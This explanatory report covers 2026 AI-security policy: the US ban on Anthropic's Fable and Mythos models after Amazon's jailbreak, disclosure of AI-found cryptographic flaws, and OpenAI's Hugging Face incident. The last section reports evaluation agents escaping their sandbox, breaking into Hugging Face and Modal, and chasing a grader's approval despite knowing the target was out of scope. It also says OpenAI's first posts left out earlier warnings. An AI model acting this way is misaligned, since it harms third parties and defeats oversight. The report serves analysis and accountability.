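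An administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would now have to go through the government. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order stating that it imposed no such requirement.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later repeated the work with other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

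Anthropic had a stake in that result, but outside specialists agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, said the researchers had asked the questions that ordinary defenders ask. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, pointed out in an interview that Amazon did not claim to have made Fable 5 do what Mythos does best, which is to search a huge program for hours and then build a complete attack (Hendrix, 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*).

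Officials could still reasonably worry that if a simple prompt got past the safeguards on an easy task, a variation might work on a harder one. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from its stronger abilities. Anthropic replied that it had deliberately set its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon had got past them only on requests within that margin.

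Someone could settle that disagreement by using Amazon's technique to ask Fable 5 for a full attack on a large program. The NSA may have tried something like this, but the government did not publish the method or the results. On the public evidence, the jailbreak was minor. An official also complained that Anthropic had launched the model knowing that someone might jailbreak it. Every AI company does the same, since nobody knows how to prevent all jailbreaks.

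More than 80 security leaders signed a letter organised by Stamos that urged Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the ban. They argued that similar abilities were already available elsewhere and that the shutdown took tools away from defenders. The claim about similar abilities is a strong reply to Amazon's report but a weaker description of Mythos 5, which Stamos called probably the best model for finding bugs. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, also opposed the ban, although he was "inclined to believe" the people who had seen the government's briefings on the threat. His main objection in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* was that officials had published no threshold, no technical finding and no way to appeal.

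Some officials judged the critics by their politics. Axios reported that the administration viewed one expert whom Anthropic had enlisted as a "radical Democrat".

### The terms for lifting the ban

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem. CAISI and the NSA told them the first changes were not good enough, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. Government testing therefore influenced the end of the ban more clearly than its beginning. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the agency's specialists did not think Fable 5 was poorly protected when it went on sale.

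On June 26, Lutnick let a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, as conditions, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if the company fell short or circumstances changed.

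None of these conditions includes a measurable standard. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026) called the result an "ad hoc licensing regime" in which a model counts as secure when the government says it is. Anthropic proposed scoring future jailbreaks on four questions: how much they add to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find. This would give companies and officials a common vocabulary, but Anthropic drafted the proposal after the dispute, and Amazon's jailbreak looks least serious on the first question.

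OpenAI faced a similar restriction without a public order. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked it to. Altman wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". The model was still on hold on July 3, but officials had lifted the restriction by the time Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) wrote *The Next Mythos Moments* later that month. The restriction on OpenAI counts against the theory that officials were only punishing Anthropic, although Anthropic received a legal threat after its launch rather than a request beforehand, as OpenAI did.

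### Other governments

Financial regulators in other countries reacted to the April announcement much as Bessent and Powell had. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on April 10, and the Bank of England planned to meet bank and insurance executives. Holding these meetings did not commit anyone to a view of how capable the model was.

Britain was in a better position to judge, because UK AISI had tested Mythos Preview itself and published results, and later helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The White House's early plan for vetting models was reportedly modelled on the British approach, according to Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026). Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that the EU was in contact with Anthropic about having European banks tested for weaknesses, and that several European governments wanted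 access to models like Mythos for their own security testing.

The June ban gave allies a different worry, that Washington could cut off technology they relied on. Some were already using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems and lost access overnight. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Just Security noted the irony that the United States had made Anthropic cut off allied governments, when NSPM-11 was meant to stop any company from doing the same to the American military.

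### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

After banning two models on security grounds in June, the administration was still not generally receptive to warnings about AI. On September 14, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On October 4, he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by national intelligence director Jay Clayton, according to the *Washington Examiner*. In early November, he told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. But on November 19, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

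These statements contradict each other less than they seem to, because the June ban was about hackers and foreign powers getting hold of a tool, a familiar security problem, while the "hoax" remark was about human extinction. Trump never accepted the warning about extinction, and Sacks, who dismissed most such concerns, conceded only that the hacking risks of Mythos were "more on the real side".

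The broader warning also appeared in China that month, when an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay was not policy, but its writers had no commercial interest in promoting an American AI model.

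### Prudence, overreaction or improvisation

Officials can make a good case that they responded sensibly to a real risk, at least until June 12. Later tests confirmed that Mythos Preview was unusually good at building exploits, and warning banks, testing models and asking for early access were all proportionate. The ban is harder to defend as a response to that risk. Amazon's jailbreak concerned the safeguards on Fable 5, yet Lutnick also cut off Mythos 5, which vetted organisations were already using with fewer safeguards. His decision makes more sense if officials also wanted to stop Anthropic from choosing its own foreign users, as the dispute over the Korean firm suggests.

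Others thought Anthropic had brought the ban on itself. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and wrote, "One reaps what one sows". Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, wrote that if "you describe your product as a munition in every press release", a government eventually believes you. There is some evidence for this, since Sacks defended the ban by arguing that Anthropic had itself marketed Mythos as a cyber weapon, according to The AI Daily Brief.

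But after two months of such language, the government had gone no further than briefings, informal pressure and a voluntary order. The ban came a day after Amazon's report. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agreed that Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature" but still held the administration responsible for a significant escalation. OpenAI's experience in August also counts against LeCun's explanation. OpenAI warned about Astra more formally than Anthropic had about Mythos, and Astra still went on sale within a month.

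The lack of standing rules explains more of what happened, including the refusal in April to let Anthropic add partners, the drug-approval comparison that lasted less than a day, and the use of an export law to recall a product. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn of "governance by streetlight", in which officials act on whatever they happen to hear about and miss what companies keep quiet. Jassy's call is a good example, since he brought up the jailbreak during a conversation about another subject. A lab that expects this treatment may also hesitate to tell the government about its next dangerous finding.

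Written rules would have given Anthropic a standard to meet and a way to appeal, and given officials a less drastic option than a worldwide ban. They would not have removed the hostility between the two sides. The government had approved a list of Mythos users, and the two sides still quarreled over additions to it.

### Did Anthropic's claims cause the policy?

Anthropic's private briefings very probably helped cause the April meetings, since officials had few other sources then. The public announcement cannot have started Washington's response, because Vance and Bessent were questioning executives a week earlier. By June, Amazon had reported a jailbreak, the NSA wanted export controls, and officials distrusted the company, so nobody can isolate the effect of Anthropic's words.

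The comparison with GPT-5.5 is the closest thing to a test of what officials were reacting to. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the early version of Mythos on UK AISI's simulated network, but OpenAI launched it without a comparable alarm, and the government did not object. That could mean officials were reacting to how each company described its model. Ball concluded instead that government specialists had recognised Mythos as more capable at hacking, and Epoch AI's index supports him. The comparison cannot separate the two explanations, because the model with the more alarming announcement was also the stronger one.

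Most of what is known about officials' reasoning comes from unnamed participants who had reason to make their own side look good. The congressional hearing on the Chinese espionage campaign was at least on the record, and most members there used Anthropic's account to support policies they already favoured. An experiment could provide more systematic evidence. Legislators' staff would read the same finding about a model, attributed at random to its developer, a competitor or a government laboratory, and then say how urgently they would act on it.

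## How flaws found by AI are disclosed: software bugs, HAWK and RSA

The White House learned of Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 during a phone call about something else, and officials had no standing rule for handling it. Ordinary software flaws, by contrast, have an established routine called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately to whoever can fix it, then publishes the details once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. AI labs now follow this routine for flaws that their models find, and the results depend mostly on whether anyone can make the repair.

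### The quarrel behind the 90-day deadline

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, finders usually reported flaws privately, often through the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Many vendors then did nothing for months or years, since their customers didn't know anything was wrong. Frustrated researchers turned to Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993, and published flaws there in full, sometimes with working exploits. They argued that criminals might already know about a flaw, and that only embarrassment made vendors act.

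Scott Culp of Microsoft argued against this practice in a 2001 essay, *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. Several worms had spread that year through flaws that researchers had publicly described, and Culp thought published exploit code had helped the worms' writers. Microsoft had already issued patches for the main flaws, but many customers hadn't installed them.

A deadline gives vendors time to fix a flaw but limits how long they can keep it secret. Project Zero, a team that Google set up in 2014 to find security flaws, gives vendors 90 days and publishes the details then if there is no fix. If a vendor issues a fix in time, the team normally waits 30 days after the fix before publishing, so that users can install it. For a flaw that attackers are already using, the vendor gets seven days. Since July 2025, the team has also publicly named the affected product and the deadline within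 about a week of reporting each flaw, without giving technical details.

The finder should give the vendor enough detail to reproduce the problem and say nothing about it publicly until the agreed date. The vendor should reply promptly, give an honest estimate of when the fix will be ready, credit the finder, and not threaten to sue.

The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 went through most of these steps. It was in OpenSSL, a free code library that much of the web used for encryption, and it let strangers read fragments of a server's memory, which could include passwords. According to a timeline the *Sydney Morning Herald* later pieced together, Google engineer Neel Mehta found the flaw by March 21, and Google began patching its own servers. Google told the OpenSSL team on April 1, and the team planned to publish a fix on April 9.

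On April 2, the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the same flaw and reported it to Finland's cybersecurity centre, which contacted OpenSSL on April 7. The OpenSSL team reasoned that if two groups had found the flaw at almost the same time, others might too, so it published the fix and an advisory that day. The flaw also got an entry in the public CVE catalogue, which numbers known flaws so that everyone can refer to the same one. The web company Cloudflare had heard about the flaw early and was already protected, but Yahoo had not heard, and its servers were exposed when the news came out.

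Two groups found Heartbleed independently, and some organizations were warned about it before others. Both problems matter more when AI models search for flaws. Several labs have similar models, so a flaw that one lab finds may not stay secret for 90 days.

### A queue of true reports

Before Mythos Preview, maintainers of open-source software complained mostly about false reports written with AI. The curl project stopped paying rewards for bug reports at the end of January 2026, largely because of these false reports. Accurate reports are more valuable, but each one creates work. Anthropic acknowledged in July that models were finding so many bugs that people were struggling to check and fix them all.

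Anthropic's figures from May show that reviewers had confirmed 1,094 serious open-source flaws. The company had reported only 530 to maintainers, so at least 564 confirmed flaws were still unreported. Part of the delay was therefore on Anthropic's side, although reporting every flaw at once would only have moved the backlog to the maintainers.

By September, maintainers had fixed 202 of the findings in Anthropic's public ledger, about 8% of those Anthropic had not withdrawn. As of May, they had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws, or 14%. The shares aren't directly comparable, because the May figures covered only serious flaws and many of the later reports may have been recent. But they don't suggest that repairs were catching up with reports.

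A hypothetical example shows why a deadline doesn't solve this. Suppose two volunteers each give a project five hours a week, and each report takes four hours to check, fix and test. In the 13 weeks before a 90-day deadline they have 130 hours, enough for 32 reports. If a lab sends 60 on the same day, 28 flaws will still be unfixed at the deadline. Deadlines were meant to push companies that had the staff to fix flaws but preferred to use them for other work. Volunteers already working at full capacity can't respond to that pressure.

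The lab can then publish the 28 flaws, which gives attackers a list, or keep waiting and build up a private stock of ways into other people's software, which a thief or a government might want. Sending a tested patch with each report would help more than moving the deadline, because the volunteers would only have to review the patch. Money for maintainers would help too, though somebody who knows the code still has to approve each change.

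The waiting period after a fix has also become more dangerous. Attackers can learn from a patch what was wrong with the old version, and Mythos Preview was especially good at turning known flaws into exploits. Project Zero allows an extra 30 days on the assumption that most attackers need some time to do this. If a model can do it overnight, users who install updates a month late are exposed for most of that month.

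### How to prove a secret finding exists

While a flaw remains unpatched, outsiders have to take the lab's word for it. Anthropic partly addressed this in April by publishing hashes for 15 unrevealed reports and exploits, a technique cryptographers call a commitment. The hashes don't reveal the documents, but once Anthropic releases them, anyone can check that they haven't changed since April.

A hash can fail to keep a text secret if the text is easy to guess. On November 29, Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, said he had been briefed on a forthcoming Anthropic paper and posted a hash of its title. By 7:10 the next morning someone had worked out the title, according to the timeline in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Anyone can hash likely titles and look for a match, and an ordinary computer can test millions of guesses in seconds.

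Hoskinson had not used the standard protection, a salt, which is a long random string added to the text before hashing and revealed along with it. With a salt of 128 random bits, a guesser who had the exact title would still have to try up to 2¹²⁸ strings, far more than any computer could.

Even a well-made commitment doesn't prove that the file is correct. A lab could also commit to a hundred reports and later open only the twenty that turned out to be correct, so readers need to count the commitments the lab hasn't opened as well as those it has.

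A zero-knowledge proof goes further by showing a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Google used one in March 2026, after its researchers had greatly reduced the estimated size of the quantum computer needed to break the cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies, to prove that they had the design for the attack without publishing it. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (sysdesign-wiki, 2026) points out that Google did not present this as a settled norm. There is no established procedure for announcing that a basic building block of cryptography is weaker than people thought.

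### HAWK: a flaw in something nobody used yet

Most of the flaws that Mythos Preview found in April were programming mistakes. In July, Anthropic announced that the model had found a weakness in the mathematics of HAWK. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers, including researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research institute CWI, built it to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, and had survived two years of expert review.

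Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the work at about 60 hours and $100,000 in computing. A researcher with a background in theoretical computer science, but no expertise in this branch of cryptography, gave the model occasional guidance. The result "effectively" cut HAWK's key strength in half. Because key strength is an exponent, the estimated number of operations needed to attack the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions were still impractical to attack, but the designers would have had to double the key size to restore the intended security, and small keys were one of HAWK's main attractions.

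Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the flaw in June, four to eight weeks before publication, and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On July 28 it published a full paper with code demonstrating the attack and posted the finding to NIST's public mailing list. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that the designers confirmed the result, and *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that they withdrew HAWK the next day.

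Publishing the HAWK attack in full was the right choice. No one relied on HAWK, so the attack code endangered nobody, and NIST runs its competitions in public so that people will find such weaknesses before a scheme goes into use. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) calls HAWK "experimental" and treats the finding as a sign of what AI can contribute.

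The attack on HAWK was also unusually easy to check, since anyone could run it and see whether it recovered the key. Anthropic published a second result that day, a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. That attack is too large for anyone to run. The model devised it in about a week, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. A lab that sends such a result to a cipher's designers is asking them for weeks of expert work, just as a lab that reports a software bug is asking volunteers for an evening's work.

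### RSA: old keys that people should already have replaced

RSA is a much older system for signatures and encryption, and its strength depends on the length of the key. In November, Google DeepMind published two papers on 1024-bit keys. NIST stopped allowing new signatures with keys that short more than a decade ago, though it still lets people check old ones. Current systems generally use keys of at least 2048 bits. Kovacs (2026) stresses in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that these longer keys remain secure.

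In the first of the two papers, AI agents working with cryptographers repeated an attack that another group had carried out in September, and forged a signature in a laboratory test on a software simulation of a signing device. This took the equivalent of 391 years of work by one processor core, down from 1,380, a 3.5-fold reduction. Antipov (2026) explains in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (in Russian) that the saving came mostly from better code and organisation. The first paper also estimates a reduction of about 1,600 times for a more common type of signature, but nobody had run that version at a realistic size.

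The second paper projects that when many keys are broken in bulk, each key after the first would take about 30 times less computation. This figure comes from a mathematical model, and nobody had yet written the program. DeepMind had therefore demonstrated a moderate improvement and calculated two larger ones. A report that says only that AI "found two weaknesses in RSA" leaves out that difference and the age of the keys.

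Antipov mentions no advance warning to anyone and no attacks on live systems. A private warning would have been hard to organise because nobody owns RSA and the remaining short keys are scattered across old devices and neglected servers. The people using those keys had been able to switch to longer ones for many years, and publishing the new costs may persuade some of them to do so.

### December 2026: weaknesses in cryptography that people do use

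Anthropic ended its July post by asking what researchers should do if a model broke a system that people depend on. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models.

On November 16, Anthropic gave outside cryptographers a different set of results on the lattice mathematics behind the newest quantum-resistant standards. While they prepared a public assessment, an Anthropic engineer shared a link to the page where it would appear, and rumours spread that a lab had broken 2048-bit RSA. Germany's cybersecurity agency said it was "intensively reviewing claims" of such a break. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, presented this as a warning from the agency that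 RSA "may have been cracked".

On November 30, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of cryptographers, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The group found that the lattice attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than attacks that were already impractical. It advised everyone to continue moving to the new standards.

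Two days later, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The announcement, quoted by Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*, also ruled out an "immediate and widespread threat". Around the same time, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption immediately. Eight technology companies endorsed the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Readers had to reconcile the urgent instruction with the assurance that there was no immediate threat, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. By the end of the week, a US official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, that people did not need to hoard food.

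| Finding | In use? | Who heard first | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK, July | No | The designers, the US government and industry partners | Full paper and demonstration code |
| RSA-1024, November | Only in outdated systems | No advance notice reported | Two papers |
| Lattice results, November | Yes, in new standards | Outside cryptographers and the US government | The most important papers, with proofs |
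| Undisclosed weaknesses, December | Yes | The US government | Confirmation that they exist, without the algorithms, methods or dates |

Secrecy is easier to justify in the last case than in the others. The labs backed their claim that the problem was real by moving the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, an expensive step to take for publicity. The NSA had also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre's technical chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat.

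The joint statement contains no cryptographic commitment, although posting a salted hash would have revealed nothing and let people check the claim later. The decision to withhold the discovery dates is more troubling. The NSA protects American communications and also breaks into foreign ones, so it has a use for a weakness that nobody else knows about. Its public call to migrate suggests it put defence first, but without the dates, outsiders can't tell how long it knew about the weakness before making that call.

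The secrecy may not last either. Two labs found weaknesses separately within months, as two teams had found Heartbleed, and the companies wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". Outsiders can also find hints in defensive measures, since the NSA's guidance listed methods to remove, and Google and Mozilla soon announced plans to move away from one widely used type of key.

### Where there is no owner and no patch

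Coordinated disclosure works best for a bug in one program, where the maintainers can repair the code and users can install the new version. It suited HAWK almost as well, since the designers could withdraw it. Widely used cryptography is harder to fix because, although a replacement exists, thousands of organisations have to adopt it, and some equipment can't be updated. Migration also can't protect messages that a spy agency has already recorded and can decrypt later.

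A model's general ability to find flaws doesn't fit the disclosure routine. Anthropic could report one bug to the OpenBSD developers, but there is no equivalent party to notify that models can now find such bugs. It could restrict its own model, though that would not stop a competitor's model from finding them. EFF had made a similar objection when OpenAI called its handling of GPT-2 "responsible disclosure".

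For a dangerous AI capability, the nearest equivalent to a vendor is everyone who runs software, and the nearest equivalent to a disclosure deadline is the day another developer catches up. Labs can't set that date or know it in advance. They can give defenders a head start, as Anthropic tried to do with Project Glasswing, but there is no obvious point at which it should end. Anthropic released Fable 5 when it judged its safeguards ready, although most of the reported flaws were still unfixed.

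The disclosure routine also has no place for negative results, because bug reports describe only flaws that were found. The Cryptography Incident Review Group asked labs to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. Defenders would then know which systems to trust, and readers could compare a lab's successes with its failures.

### Reporting flaws in the models themselves

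A jailbreak is a flaw in the model, and the lab that owns the model can try to fix it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and more than 30 colleagues from AI, security and law, argued that outsiders who found such flaws had no good way to report them. Many labs' terms of use forbade the testing that reveals these flaws, so researchers risked losing their accounts or being sued. A technique that works on one company's model often works on others, but nobody was responsible for telling the other companies.

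They proposed a standard report form and rules of conduct for testers. Companies would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and promise not to punish people who tested in good faith. A shared centre would send each report to every developer the flaw might affect, much as CERT does for software.

Developers and governments have since adopted parts of this. The European Code of Practice, published four months later, is the closest thing AI has to Project Zero's deadline. Signatories promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow basic rules, and may not delay publication by more than 30 business days unless publishing would materially increase a serious risk. These rules cover evaluators the company has accepted, so an outsider who finds a jailbreak by chance gets less protection. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for other companies, published a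 template promise of legal protection for AI testers, which companies can choose to adopt.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and gives the public a way to report them too. These incidents are mainly events such as deaths, injuries and models deceiving their developers in dangerous ways, so a jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause harm would not normally count.

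Labs also pay for jailbreaks. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that would get ChatGPT Agent to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Entrants had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Keeping the answers secret is sensible, but the agreement leaves out the last step of coordinated disclosure, in which the public learns what was wrong and whether the company fixed it.

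The shared centre is where practice differs most from what Longpre and colleagues wanted. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities with one another, but independent researchers are not party to the agreement. The agreement also had not produced a common way to rate the seriousness of jailbreaks by the time Amazon found one in Fable 5.

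## OpenAI and Hugging Face in July 2026: disclosing an incident the lab caused

Coordinated disclosure assumes that whoever finds a flaw reports it before using it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models found flaws in the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and used them to break in. OpenAI learned what its models had done only after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion.

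OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. AI agents running on the models got out of their isolated test environment and onto the internet. They then used exposed login credentials and previously unknown flaws to reach part of Hugging Face's internal systems, although nobody had told them to attack a real company.

OpenAI then had to write an incident report. Such reports are easier to check than most announcements about dangerous capabilities, because the victim has its own records. In this case the victim, Hugging Face, published before OpenAI did. Anthropic had named no victims of the Chinese espionage campaign, so outsiders had only Anthropic's account to rely on.

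### Six weeks of statements

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, reported that an "autonomous AI agent system" carried out the whole intrusion and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had told law enforcement and recovered a log of more than 17,000 actions, but it didn't know which model had taken them. It suggested a jailbroken commercial model or an open one without restrictions, and didn't mention the possibility that an AI lab was running a test.

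OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI's security staff to suspicious activity in their own research systems, and on July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that its intruder had taken some of the same credentials. OpenAI (2026) announced its models' role in a blog post on July 21, added to the post on July 28 and 29, and published a 37-page technical report with another blog post on August 26.

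| Point | July 21 | July 28 and 29 | August 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unreleased model | "An even more capable pre-release model" | A research prototype "never intended for public release", now deactivated | About the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, trained to be persistent and to work with other agents; it did most of the hacking |
| Others affected | None mentioned | Four accounts on four other services, and a few more in other tests | Also a customer's application on the cloud service Modal, which an agent broke into |
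| Who noticed | OpenAI's security team found the activity "internally" | No change | OpenAI's alert came three days after Hugging Face's post |
| Earlier warnings | None mentioned | None mentioned | Signs in May, alerts on June 27 and July 5 |
| What the agents wanted | The answers to the test | No change | Many already had the answers and wanted to satisfy the grader |

The change in the model's description helped OpenAI. A "pre-release" model sounds like the next product, and the July 28 update ruled that out by stating that no model planned for upcoming release was "involved in exploiting Hugging Face". The statement was accurate but narrow, because the trouble was still connected to OpenAI's next product line. OpenAI's technical report disclosed that on July 19 a different internal model, from the same family as Astra, had used material left behind by the earlier agents to regain administrator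 access to one of OpenAI's own systems. That model hadn't attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not plan to release it either.

OpenAI's account of what happened at the other services became more serious between July and August. In July, it wrote that the agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts, one of which relayed their traffic. The relay seems to be the application on Modal. In August, OpenAI said that an agent had taken over that application by exploiting it, which is more serious than logging in with exposed credentials. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised.

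The most important addition was the history of the incident. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent communicating with other agents through an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software service. The responders took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet on July 8.

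The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), has nearly the same sentence but with "should" instead of "could", which makes it an admission of fault.

OpenAI connected the two investigations only on July 20, so it can't fairly be blamed for leaving all of this out on July 21. But its staff had known about the June alert and the outage for weeks, and neither July update mentioned them.

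### The language of the first post

OpenAI titled the July post "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The title does not mention that OpenAI's software had attacked Hugging Face, but early in the text OpenAI states that its models "drove" the incident. It then calls the event "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and describes the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Near the end, OpenAI encourages defenders to apply for trusted access, its programme for giving security staff greater use of its models' hacking skills. OpenAI does not apologise in the post, although Hugging Face, the victim, had apologised to its users for any disruption.

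There is a good case that the post was candid. OpenAI published it about a day after making the connection, named a model it was offering to customers, and disclosed that it had reduced the safeguards. The invitation also had a practical purpose. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards stopped them from processing the malicious commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers. Trusted access is meant to solve that problem for defenders.

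Some security specialists read the disclosure as a sales pitch. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins calling it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Heather Ceylan, the security chief of the software company Box, found the spin "a little too clean". In her view, OpenAI got to show off a frightening capability while appearing responsible, and Hugging Face got to promote open collaboration.

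OpenAI's later conduct is better evidence of candour than the speed of its announcement. Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their records, so OpenAI would probably have been identified soon anyway. In the July post, OpenAI was frank about what the models did but wrote little about what its staff had missed. In August it wrote that the incident "should never have occurred", called it a "warning shot", and reported that it had paused some training and was still holding back its largest planned run, at significant cost.

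### Victim, press and campaigners

OpenAI's post ends with a quotation from Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive. He thanked OpenAI and called the incident "possibly the first of its kind". He also argued that it showed the need for broad access to AI, a position that suits a business built on open models. Four days later he took a firmer tone, asking OpenAI to release details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Journalists were also pressing for details, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, "dodged questions" at a media event on July 23, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

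Straight Arrow found that national media mostly adopted OpenAI's framing. ABC7's headline described the technology as acting "on its own" in an "unprecedented" hack, and CNBC wrote that the models "broke out". Both descriptions fairly summarized OpenAI's announcement, but neither told readers that the company had run a hacking test without adequate containment.

Campaigners focused on OpenAI. In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode compared the company with a lettuce producer that had withdrawn its product while officials investigated an outbreak of illness. He complained that OpenAI was admitting it didn't know how to prevent a repeat. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said that if a foreign state had done the same thing, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage".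 Chaudhry's comparison is more useful for judging the damage than for judging guilt because, as Hutchins pointed out, hacking is a crime only when done knowingly.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* raised the opposite concern, that few people were ready to face the implications. The columnist disclosed having a fiancé who works at Anthropic.

### Was the AI "rogue"?

Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that the framing amounted to "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model". Journalists added the word "rogue", which does not appear in OpenAI's July post, although the post's description of models "going to extreme lengths" suggests something similar. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* even attributes the claim that the agents had "gone rogue" to OpenAI. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in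 Plain English* rejects the term and asks readers to distinguish what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted.

The word "rogue" is partly apt. No person directed the attack, and some agents joined in after noting in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, though others declined to take part. But "rogue" also suggests a machine with ambitions of its own, and these agents were trying to get a passing score on a test OpenAI had set. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, and the agents had been trained to be persistent.

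OpenAI's later tests also suggest that the set-up was responsible for much of what happened. When OpenAI ran the models in the same kind of test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The company also found that its system for monitoring models' reasoning, which it had not switched on for the original tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Outsiders can't check either result. The results suggest that OpenAI's products are much safer than the models in the incident, and that the company already had tools that might have prevented the attack.

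### The outside review

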